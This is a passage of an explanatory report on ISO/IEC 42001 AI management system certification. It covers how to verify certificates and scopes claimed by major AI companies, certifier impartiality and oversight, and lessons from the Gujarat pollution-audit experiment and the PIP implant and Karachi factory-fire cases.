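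Many certifiers also publish this information. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets visitors search by company, certificate number or standard. A BSI entry for an information security certificate lists the holder as Microsoft Limited, at an address in Reading, England, so the certificate is not evidence about Microsoft's parent company. The certificate started in 2013 but refers to the 2022 edition of the standard, because a certificate can continue through several editions.

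The reader then has to check the certifier's accreditation, which applies to particular standards. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman, for example, lists information security among the management systems the firm may certify. For an AI management system certificate, the certifier's current schedule from its accreditation body should list ISO/IEC 42001 or AI management systems.

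Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* states unusually clearly that ANAB has accredited the firm for information security certification but not for ISO/IEC 42001. The firm warns that no certificate it issues under its AI scheme is currently accredited. A customer who saw only that ANAB had accredited the firm could easily assume that the accreditation covered its AI certificates.

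A missing accreditation mark is a reason to check, but it does not prove that the certificate is unaccredited, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 makes the mark optional. A mark can also be wrong. For example, UKAS granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, so a 2025 certificate to that standard with a UKAS mark would need explaining. The reader should also confirm that the accreditation body has signed the Global ACI arrangement.

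If a certificate is unaccredited, no accreditation body has checked whether the certifier was competent to do the audit. The certificate may still be genuine and the audit good.

### What six AI companies say their certificates cover

The scopes below come from company announcements and compliance pages, which are less precise than certificates.

When Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it named four services. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* refers customers to the certificate, available through their AWS accounts, for the list of covered services. When AWS reported that its surveillance audit had no findings, it sent readers to a web page for the full list of its ISO-certified services. But that page, AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* (2026), lists seven other ISO standards and not ISO/IEC 42001. A reader who followed the link could wrongly conclude that the AI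 certificate covers Amazon Rekognition, an image recognition service that is on the page but was not among the four.

Oracle gives the most detail. In an undated announcement, it names the legal entity, Oracle America, Inc., and five AI management systems, each covering a group of services. It lists its roles for its health services as AI provider and AI producer, and its activities for Oracle Fusion Cloud Applications as application development, engineering and operations. A customer can therefore see which management system covers a product, but not whether the work includes training a language model.

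Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, announced Microsoft's first certificate in March 2025, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. In July, Microsoft (2025) added Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. The Polish technology site CentrumXP counts eight certified products, including GitHub Copilot, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*. It also reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot used mainly one family of models when it was first certified and several a year later, under the same product name.

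Reports of Copilot's 2026 audit also need careful reading because they leave unclear what kind of audit it was. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* describes a recertification with no nonconformities. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it both a recertification and a surveillance audit. The usual cycle would require a surveillance audit a year after certification. If this was one, the auditors may not have examined the whole system.

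Google and Anthropic make broader statements. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced a certificate for Google Cloud's AI management system without giving its scope. Google now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, and refers readers to IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates, for the certificate.

It is unclear whether Google's AI certificate covers the Gemini app for everyone who uses it. Google's quality management certificate, from EY CertifyPoint (2026), covers Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace only for "Enterprise Customers". The AI certificate may not have the same limit, but the product names do not show whether it does.

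Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman had certified "our AI management system". The announcement mentions testing, monitoring and the company's safety research but does not place any of them inside the scope, and it refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, lists the certificate and directs users of consumer plans to another article. This suggests, but does not prove, that the scope is limited to commercial products.

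The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the legal entity and is dated 21 October 2025. That is when the registry entry was created or renewed, nine months after Anthropic announced the certificate, so readers can't use it to work out when the certificate expires.

OpenAI's status is unconfirmed. CEPA lists OpenAI as a certificate holder but gives no certifier, date or scope. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a third-party tracker, reports confirming the certificate on OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June 2026. The tracker is weak evidence because it also records that a link for Datadog had been attached to OpenAI's entry by mistake.

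OpenAI's statements do not support the claim. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which products its information security and privacy certificates cover and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to its *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. However, two of those four are also missing from the July table, so a standard's absence there does not prove that OpenAI lacks the certificate. A buyer should ask OpenAI for a certificate number and check it with the certifier.

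| Company | What it names as covered | Model training | Consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe | Not stated | None named |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not stated | Gemini app named, but not which users |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system, listed with its commercial products | Not stated | Not stated |
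| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, with more reported since | Not stated | Not stated |
| Oracle | Five groups of cloud, health, life sciences and business services | Not stated, though it is a producer for health services | None named |
| OpenAI | No confirmed certificate | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these announcements states whether the scope includes safety research or the company's own use of its models. The certificates or SoAs may specify this. IBM was more specific in public about models. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) ties IBM's certificate to the management system for its Granite language models.

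### What a certificate holder may claim

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to control what their clients say about certification. The client must not imply that the certifier has certified a product, service or process, or that the certificate applies to activities or sites outside its scope. The certifier's mark cannot go on a product or its packaging. Packaging may carry a written statement about the management system if the statement identifies the client, the standard and the certifier.

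Suppose Norwick's certificate covers only its business API.

| Norwick's claim | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Our management system for the business API is certified to ISO/IEC 42001", with the certifier's name | Accurate |
| "Norwick is ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | Risky, because readers may assume that it includes the chatbot |
| "Our language model is ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | Not allowed, because it presents the model as certified |
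| The certifier's mark on the chatbot's start page | Not allowed, because it marks a product, which is also outside the scope |

Some real claims come close to the third example. Google writes that its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app "are certified", and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* refers to "certified AI services". This wording is hard to reconcile with the rule, though both companies also explain that the standard concerns management systems, so an attentive reader can work out the meaning. Oracle avoided the problem by announcing certification for "multiple AIMS". Manfra went further than Google and Microsoft's product wording, writing that the certificate assures customers that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations", although an audit of a management system does not test whether the services meet such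 standards.

A certifier must act on misleading claims. It can ask the client to correct the claim. It can also suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the misuse or, if necessary, go to court. Certifiers may review a client's website between audits.

Customers can also mistake a supplier's certificate for their own. AWS warns that using its services does not make a company certified, and a firm that runs Microsoft 365 Copilot still has to manage how it uses the tool.

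### Disputes during an application or audit

Before the audit starts, Norwick might propose the business-service scope while its certifier insists that training is a significant process. If they cannot agree, the certifier can decline the application, and Norwick could then apply to a more lenient certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires applicants to name any consultants they used on the management system, but not to disclose an earlier refusal. The first certifier has to keep a record of the application but normally cannot warn the second.

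If Ruth, the lead auditor, discovers during the audit that the business division retrains the model for large customers, she has to discuss any change to the audit's scope with Norwick and report it to the certifier. Covering more people and another role would probably require more audit days. Norwick could refuse the extra work, but Ruth must still conclude in her report whether the scope of certification is appropriate, and the certifier can refuse a certificate if it isn't.

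A dispute about a finding follows a similar route. Norwick might argue that the head of safety's approval by telephone was good enough for the Friday release. At the closing meeting, the auditors must make sure that Norwick understands the finding, but Norwick does not have to accept it. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the certifier, and the audit report must mention it. The people who decide on the certificate can therefore consider Norwick's argument first.

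### Appeals by the client

If the certifier refuses the certificate, Norwick can appeal. The appeal goes to the same certifier, but the people handling it must not have carried out the audit or made the decision. They gather the evidence needed to check the appeal and consider the results of similar appeals. The certifier must acknowledge the appeal, report on progress and give formal notice when the process ends. It must not retaliate against Norwick.

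ISO/IEC 42006 requires the team handling an appeal to be as well qualified as the people who review audit reports. The rule is sensible because Norwick's appeal might depend on whether a bias test was large enough. A small certifier could find the rule difficult to meet, because it needs AI specialists to hear the appeal in addition to those who conducted the audit and reviewed the report.

The appeal might succeed completely, or the certifier might keep the finding but downgrade it from major to minor. In the second case, Norwick would need only an acceptable plan for correcting it before certification.

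ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no deadline for deciding an appeal. It also doesn't extend the six-month limit for verifying the correction of a major nonconformity when there is an appeal. If Norwick waits for the result before starting the correction, it may have to repeat stage 2, so it should usually appeal and make the correction at the same time.

### Complaints from outsiders

Anyone can complain to a certifier about a certified client. Suppose a job applicant believes that an employer rejected her because Norwick's model ranks foreign names lower. The certifier first checks whether the complaint concerns a certification activity it is responsible for. If so, it examines whether Norwick's management system is working. It might ask how Norwick handled earlier complaints, whether the impact assessment covered recruitment, and who reviewed the bias tests. It would not decide whether the employer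 had broken the law, nor would it order anyone to compensate her.

The certifier must refer a valid complaint to Norwick at an appropriate time, so the complainant should ask how the certifier will protect her identity. The process has to respect confidentiality for both sides. As with an appeal, someone not involved in the subject of the complaint must make or approve the decision. Whenever possible, the certifier should send her progress reports and the result.

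Complaints about misleading claims are much easier to prove. If Norwick's certificate covers only the API but its advertising presents the chatbot as certified, the complainant can send the certifier the certificate and the advertisement. She does not need to see Norwick's records or to know how the model works.

### Taking a dispute to the accreditation body

A client or complainant dissatisfied with a certifier can complain to its accreditation body. AWS, Anthropic and Oracle all name Schellman as their certifier, so a complaint about how Schellman handled any of those certificates could go to ANAB, which accredited it for the AI standard. Accreditation bodies normally expect the complainant to have raised the matter with the certifier first.

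The accreditation body examines whether the certifier followed the rules. It does not usually repeat the audit or take over the decision on the certificate. But it may be able to establish facts that the complainant cannot, because its contract with the certifier can allow the certifier to share confidential files. The certifier has to tell the client what it has released, unless the law forbids telling them.

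People can take serious disputes outside the certification system. In August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA issued a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, to the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. In 2018, victims' families and labour groups took a complaint about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point. This government office can mediate complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, but it cannot force a company to settle. The mediation ended without a settlement.

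### Reduced scope, suspension and withdrawal

A certifier can respond to a serious problem without ending certification at once, for example by asking for a correction or holding a special audit at short notice. If the problem is persistent or serious, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires stronger action.

| Action | When the certifier takes it | Effect on Norwick |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced scope | One part of the certified work persistently or seriously fails the requirements | Norwick keeps a certificate for the rest and must change all its advertising |
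| Suspension | The management system persistently or seriously fails, Norwick prevents a required audit, or Norwick asks for a suspension | The certificate is temporarily invalid |
| Withdrawal | Norwick does not resolve the cause of a suspension in time, and reducing the scope would not solve the problem | Norwick loses the certificate and must stop using advertising that refers to it |

A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. The certifier sets the deadline and must restore the certificate if Norwick fixes the problem. A client can also request a suspension, perhaps during a reorganisation, so a suspended certificate does not prove that auditors found a failure.

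A reduced scope is harder for outsiders to notice because the directory still shows a valid certificate and only the description has changed. A customer who relies on Norwick's chatbot should keep a copy of the original certificate and compare its scope with the current one each year. Revised certificates must be distinguishable from earlier ones, so a new version number is a useful warning.

### What confidentiality hides

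An outsider can learn that Norwick's certificate is suspended but has no right to learn why. The audit report and findings stay confidential unless the client publishes them. Anything that complainants and regulators tell the certifier about the client is also confidential. After a complaint, the certifier decides together with the client and the complainant whether to publish the complaint's subject and outcome, and how much to reveal.

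A poor audit is therefore difficult to prove. The job applicant might show that Norwick's model treats foreign names unfairly, but she could not tell from the public certificate whether the auditors had missed the problem, found it and accepted a plan to correct it, or never sampled the recruitment service. Each possibility would reflect differently on the certifier.

Companies can also choose which results to publicise. AWS and Microsoft had good reason to announce that their audits had no findings, but a company with several minor nonconformities can keep its certificate without disclosing them. A company's silence is only weak evidence of a problem, because many companies with good results do not publish them either.

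The client can choose to release much more. Microsoft offers both the Copilot certificate and the audit report through its Service Trust Portal. A business buying access to Norwick's model could ask for the SoA and the audit report, and require in the contract that Norwick report any suspension or reduction in scope. The rejected job applicant has no such contract, so she may learn nothing beyond the certifier's reply to her complaint.

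## Judging whether the certifier can be relied on

Because audit findings usually stay confidential, people who read a certificate have to rely heavily on a certifier that the client chose and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, find the same arrangement in financial auditing, credit ratings, food safety and certification to ISO 14001. This gives the auditor a reason to understate problems, because a lenient certifier keeps its client and loses little unless somebody later discovers what it missed.

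### What the impartiality rules prevent

Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additions in ISO/IEC 42006, both of which NABCB reproduces, mainly restrict other ties between a certifier and its client. The table also includes two rules from elsewhere in the standards, on who makes the certification decision and on outsourcing.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier, and any company it controls, may not sell management system consultancy. It also may not advise its AI clients on information security, data protection or risk management | Auditors judging their own firm's advice | The certifier can teach public courses and sell the client other certificates |
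| The certifier may not conduct internal audits for its clients, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments" | Auditors relying on their own earlier work | The client still chooses its internal auditors |
| A two-year gap follows an internal audit, or consultancy by a related firm or by a person who now works for the certifier | A consultant returning as auditor a few months later | Friendships and hopes of future work can last longer |
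| People outside the audit team decide on the certificate | A team approving its own audit | They work for the same company, which wants to keep the same client |
| The certifier may not outsource AI management system audits | Another firm doing audits that the certifier barely supervises | The certifier can hire individual freelance auditors |
| The certifier may not market its services together with a consultancy's | Promises of an easier certificate through a favoured consultant | Consultants can steer clients towards a certifier they know to be lenient |

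Suppose a consultant finishes writing Norwick's risk procedures in March 2027 and then joins the certifier. She could audit other companies immediately, but she should not take part in Norwick's certification before March 2029. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls a gap of at least two years a "recognized mitigation", an accepted way to reduce the threat to her impartiality.

Under these rules, the client still pays the certifier. Clause 5 requires the certifier to analyse threats to its impartiality, including its finances and any commission it pays for referrals, and to show how it deals with them. The certifier must also consult people with an interest in its work, such as regulators, consumer groups and its clients' customers, without letting one interest dominate. These steps could expose an obvious problem, such as a small certifier earning a third of its income from Norwick. But the certifier writes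 the analysis itself, and its top management decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Clause 5 does not limit how much of a certifier's income may come from one client, or require clients to change certifiers after a number of years.

The certifier can also have more money at stake than the price of one audit. If Norwick buys its quality and information security certificates from the same certifier, the certifier could lose all three contracts in a dispute over the AI audit.

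There is a reasonable case for letting clients choose their certifier. Norwick can look for one that understands language models, whereas an official who assigned auditors might send whoever was free. A certifier also has a reason to protect its reputation, because its certificates lose their value if customers stop believing them. That incentive is weaker when customers ask only whether a supplier has a certificate, not who issued it.

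### How accreditation bodies supervise certifiers

An accreditation body assesses a certifier by visiting its office and witnessing its audits. At the office, assessors read client files, auditors' records and the certifier's analysis of its conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, allows an accreditation cycle of up to five years, with no more than two years between on-site assessments. If the certifier breaks the rules, the accreditation body can demand corrections or narrow, suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

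Reviewing files and watching audits catch different mistakes. An assessor who read the Norwick file could see that the certifier had quoted 6 audit days for work that required 11.5, or had sent nobody who understood bias testing. The file would not show a release that Ruth, the lead auditor, had missed. An assessor who watched her at Norwick might notice that she never asked for the deployment log. But Ruth would know she was being watched, and the assessor would see only a few of the certifier's audits.

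Accreditation bodies had to work out what good AI audits look like while certifiers were already selling them. Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* describes how the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) did this. Before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, the SCC ran a pilot that assessed an organisation's management system against the draft and separately reviewed AI products and services. It used the results to decide what competence to require of auditors and what to look for when witnessing their audits. The SCC then accredited its first AI certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, and later began moving that accreditation to the final text.

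The SCC also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, and that certifiers in higher-risk fields should combine it with sector schemes. Forestry and food safety schemes, for example, add testable criteria and sampling rules. Such criteria and rules would make witnessing more useful, because an assessor can tell whether an auditor applied a fixed sampling rule correctly, but would find it harder to say that an auditor was wrong to accept Norwick's risk assessment as adequate.

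Accreditation bodies also have a conflict of interest, because the certifiers they assess pay them. It is usually milder than the certifiers' own conflict, because where a country has a single national accreditation body, a certifier that dislikes the body's assessors cannot easily go elsewhere. Withdrawing accreditation, the harshest sanction, harms every client that holds one of the certifier's certificates, including those that deserved them, so an accreditation body has some reason to settle for corrections.

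### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

The scheme already had safeguards, some stricter than those in management system certification. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to requalify every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, everyone involved told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper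 audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its auditors. For the other group, they made four changes:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random
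- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later
- in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000

The engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories that still chose their own auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent measurements in both groups.

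| Result | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How far the share of legal readings in audits exceeded the share in repeat readings, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings.

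To check whether the reformed scheme had attracted better auditors, Duflo and colleagues compared reports from audit firms that worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported higher pollution at factories they were assigned to than at factories that had hired them. Factories in the reformed group also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up.

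Management system certification uses little of what changed in Gujarat.

| Remedy in Gujarat | Equivalent in management system certification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None. The client chooses the certifier, which chooses the team |
| A fixed fee from a central fund | None. Minimum audit times put some limit on cheap, hurried audits, but the client still pays |
| Unannounced repeat measurements | A weak one. Assessors witness some audits but do not normally repeat them |
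| Higher pay for accuracy | None |

The experiment can't show which remedy mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. They argue that each supports the others. Higher fees alone would not stop a factory from secretly paying the auditor for a good report, and repeat readings would achieve less if factories could still pick auditors known to be lenient. If they are right, witnessing more certification audits would only partly help while clients still chose their certifier.

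Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a risk assessment is good enough, whereas a pollution reading has a right answer. The regulator in Gujarat could also cut off a factory's electricity, and no certifier has comparable power over Norwick. In the factory inspections that Short and colleagues studied, who paid made a difference in the same direction as in Gujarat, but a much smaller one.

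However, some evidence in an AI audit can be checked as easily as a pollution reading. A second auditor could return to Norwick unannounced, get the deployment log and trace three releases to check whether Ruth had described them correctly. If that took one day, and the certifier did it for one client in five, it would add an average of 0.2 days per audit, or about 1% of the 17.5 days calculated for the whole of Norwick.

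### What certification achieves

Even an honest, competent certifier can have little effect if the standard itself does not change how companies behave. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) studied this for ISO 9001 by comparing companies in California that adopted the standard with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in total.

The adopters were far more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment, total payroll and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

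Better-run companies may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive, so certification itself may contribute little to their survival. Matching removes differences that researchers can measure, such as size or industry, but not, say, whether the chief executive keeps good records and plans ahead. A randomised experiment could settle this, but few companies would let a researcher decide whether they adopt a standard.

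Certification can also speed up a supplier's sales growth without improving its management, if large customers buy only from certified suppliers. Norwick could gain sales this way from ISO/IEC 42001, which would please its investors without making its model any safer.

Comparing only survivors can distort the results in the opposite direction, making the benefit to growth look smaller than it is. If certification kept some weak companies alive, they would lower the certified group's average growth, while weak uncertified companies would have closed and dropped out of the comparison.

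The injury figures are the most relevant for judging AI certificates because they concern harm rather than commercial success. A small fall in injury rates without a fall in costs could mean that companies prevented minor accidents but not serious ones, or it could be chance. Either way, it is a reason not to assume that a standard that helps companies grow also prevents rare and severe harm. However, ISO 9001 does not aim at workplace safety, while ISO/IEC 42001 explicitly requires companies to assess harm to people.

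The AI standard is only three years old, so researchers have had little time to follow certified companies. A good study would record complaints, incidents and test results before and after certification, and compare them with those of companies that had applied but not yet been audited. Both groups would have chosen to seek certification, which would remove part of the selection problem.

### The PIP breast implants

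Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. EU law required a notified body, a certifier designated by a national government, to assess the implants before PIP could sell them. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design file for its silicone implants in 2004. From late 2002, PIP secretly filled many implants with a cheaper, unapproved silicone gel.

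TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, after PIP had sold nearly a million implants worldwide. The implants ruptured unusually often and the gel could cause inflammation, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed.

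PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel whenever they learned that an audit was coming, and they deleted its purchase from the computer records. But they did not falsify the records for the approved gel. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, reports that these records showed no purchases of approved gel in 2004, although PIP made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years. The auditors visited that November, and they acknowledged checking the purchasing department during their audits.

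#### What the courts decided

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also found that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation.

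A French commercial court in Toulon held the TÜV companies liable in 2013, an appeal court found no fault in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence announced two rulings against the certifier. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million in total. It rejected another 6,205 claims because the documents did not establish that the women had the certified implants.

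TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that it had followed professional standards, including the 2006 edition of ISO/IEC 17021, which call for periodic audits and sampling. To find the missing gel, the auditors would have had to pick out orders for one material among many, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stock. TÜV Rheinland argued that auditors did not have to do this unless they had a reason to suspect fraud.

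The Cour de cassation rejected this. It upheld the finding that the mismatch between gel and implants, in records the auditors had checked, was itself an obvious warning. An unannounced visit would have exposed the undeclared gel, because PIP hid it only before announced visits. Simply asking the supplier of the declared gel would also have shown that PIP had to be using something else. The court therefore confirmed that the TÜV companies had breached their duties. But it quashed the order to compensate the claimants, because the appeal court had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, a date before the fraud began. It sent those questions to an appeal court in Lyon.

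Courts elsewhere ruled in the certifier's favour. TÜV Rheinland reports in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that more than 240 German decisions dismissed claims against it, and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims. It maintains that a private certifier could not have detected the fraud. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV.

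#### What went wrong in the audits

PIP's fraud caused the harm, and no certifier can promise to catch deception that runs throughout a client's company. But the fraud left a simple trace, and TÜV's auditors missed it because of how they worked. They apparently examined purchasing without asking whether the purchases matched production, and they announced their visits. The scope does not explain the failure, because they were already checking purchases. The French ruling did not find that TÜV had been lenient to keep a client.

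Auditors of AI companies could make the same mistake, and can avoid it in the same way. Suppose Norwick's records list three training runs in the past year, but its cloud invoices show that it rented enough computing power for ten. There may be an innocent reason, such as failed runs or heavy use of the chatbot, or Norwick may have trained a model that never went through the impact assessment. Ruth and Daniel could compare the two figures without seeing any source code, and the supplier that issued the invoices has no reason to help Norwick hide anything.

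### The Ali Enterprises factory

RINA certified the Karachi clothing factory to SA8000, a standard that explicitly covers health and safety, child labour, working hours and wages. Three weeks later, the factory had a fatal fire, and survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows.

The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012) reconstructed how the factory passed inspection. A Pakistani partner, RI&CA, rather than RINA itself, inspected the factory between 25 June and 5 July. Industry officials told the newspaper that RINA never sent its own staff to Karachi and supervised its partner by telephone and at meetings in the Middle East. RINA replied that it had held "periodic internal audits and meetings" with the partner's owner, but would not say where or when.

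Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, visited the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering it as a supplier. He found a locked fire exit every time. On the last visit, managers showed him signed forms stating that workers had received safety training. When he asked the workers, they told him they had never had the training or signed the forms.

A government subsidy may have influenced the result. Pakistan's government subsidised SA8000 inspections by up to 400,000 rupees, about $4,100, but paid the full amount only if the factory received a certificate. In 2011, Social Accountability International (SAI), which owns the standard, advised certifiers to stop taking the subsidies from factories unless they could demonstrate impartiality. Two certifiers stopped, but RINA's partner continued.

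The partner's inspections also led to certificates at an unusually high rate. They produced 118 between 2007 and 2012, about five times the rate of Bureau Veritas, a larger firm that issued 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long. The difference could have had an innocent cause, such as lower prices, but it worried a team of British monitors who checked on inspectors in Pakistan, and one of them told SAI. The organisation that accredited SA8000 certifiers increased its oversight but took no further action before the fire.

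#### Who was at fault

The scope is hard to blame, since SA8000 covers fire safety. Whether RI&CA's inspectors lacked skill is uncertain because RINA refused to publish their report, citing confidentiality, but checking whether a fire exit opens takes little expertise. Deception by the factory played a part. A supervisor said that managers put up first-aid boxes for inspections and removed them afterwards. But deception is not a sufficient explanation, since Shaikh detected similar tricks by talking to workers. The subsidy and the weak supervision of the partner look more important, although only the inspection report could show whether the inspectors missed the hazards or ignored them.

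In their 2018 complaint, as summarised by OECD Watch, victims' families and labour groups went further, alleging that RINA should have found child labour, forced overtime and inadequate fire systems, and insisted on improvements before issuing a certificate. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, written by one of the complainants, says that RINA refused to sign a mediated agreement that would have led to payments to the families and better auditing. Italy's National Contact Point, which ran the mediation, then recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" (Clean Clothes Campaign, *Italy*, 2020). RINA (2021) replied that it would carry out the proposed measures as far as possible.

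SAI's founder, Alice Tepper Marlin, told The New York Times that the fire had shaken her, but she still defended certification as vital in countries with corrupt governments and weak unions. She has a fair point, since without certification there may have been no inspection at all, but she doesn't address the objection that a false certificate can be worse than none because it gives buyers a reason to stop checking. The factory owners' lawyer used the certificate in their defence.

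After the fire, RINA suspended its relationship with the partner and began spot-checking other factories certified in its name. SAI and the accreditation organisation announced that RINA would no longer issue SA8000 certificates in Pakistan. Accreditors therefore had an effective sanction but used it three months too late.

#### Whether the AI rules would have helped

The ban on outsourcing in ISO/IEC 42006 addresses one cause directly, because a certifier could not pass Norwick's audit to a local company as RINA did. The ban may leave a gap, however. ISO/IEC 17021-1 separately allows a certifier to work through partnerships, agents and franchisees if it controls them effectively, so a certifier might describe its local company as a franchise. The accreditation body would then have to find out who employs and supervises the auditors.

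ISO/IEC 17021-1 is less clear about payments that depend on success. Suppose an investor promises to reimburse Norwick for the audit only if Norwick obtains the certificate. The standard does not mention such a deal, but the certifier must not let financial pressure compromise its impartiality. If the certifier knows about the promise, it should treat the promise as a threat to its impartiality and record what it did in response. The easiest solution is for the investor to pay regardless of the result.

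### Whether a certifier pays for a bad audit

A certifier that had to compensate people for a careless audit would have a stronger reason to be strict. ISO/IEC 42006 requires AI certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss. The cover must be in proportion to their clients' annual revenue, but the standard does not set a ratio. A small firm that certifies one of the largest technology companies could find this requirement demanding.

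According to a note in the standard, this insurance covers damage that results when a client breaches its organisational obligations by failing to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification, not product liability. If Norwick had followed every procedure and its chatbot still gave a user dangerous medical advice, the user would have no obvious claim against the certifier. A claim would be more plausible if the auditors had seen that nobody was reviewing medical complaints and had certified Norwick anyway.

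The PIP rulings give only limited guidance. The law firm CMS concluded in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that a certifier cannot necessarily defend itself by pointing to the client's fraud if a thorough inspection would have exposed it. It also noted that the French court recognised a duty to the distributors who sold the implants as well as to patients. But the duties of notified bodies came from an EU law intended partly to protect patients. Voluntary AI certification has no such legal basis, so a job applicant whom Norwick's model ranks unfairly would probably find it harder to sue the certifier. Norwick has a contract with the certifier but is unlikely to complain that the audit was too lenient.

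Courts also take years to decide liability. PIP's fraud became public in 2010, and French courts were still deciding in 2023 how much the certifier owed. A young certification company could close long before such a case ended. A certifier that fears lawsuits might also protect itself by collecting more signed documents, which would not have exposed the forged training forms in Karachi.

### What a customer can check

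ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to publish their policy on impartiality and their procedures for refusing, suspending and withdrawing certificates. The clause on public information does not require them to publish how often they refuse, suspend or withdraw one. A customer can still ask, and can be somewhat cautious about a certifier that has issued many certificates and never refused or suspended one.

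Norwick's customers could also ask the company whether anyone's payment depended on the certificate, who had advised it on its management system, and whether that adviser had recommended the certifier. A customer with a lot at stake should consider an audit of its own. Shaikh worked for a potential buyer, and his visits to the factory in Karachi provided more reliable information than the certificate did.

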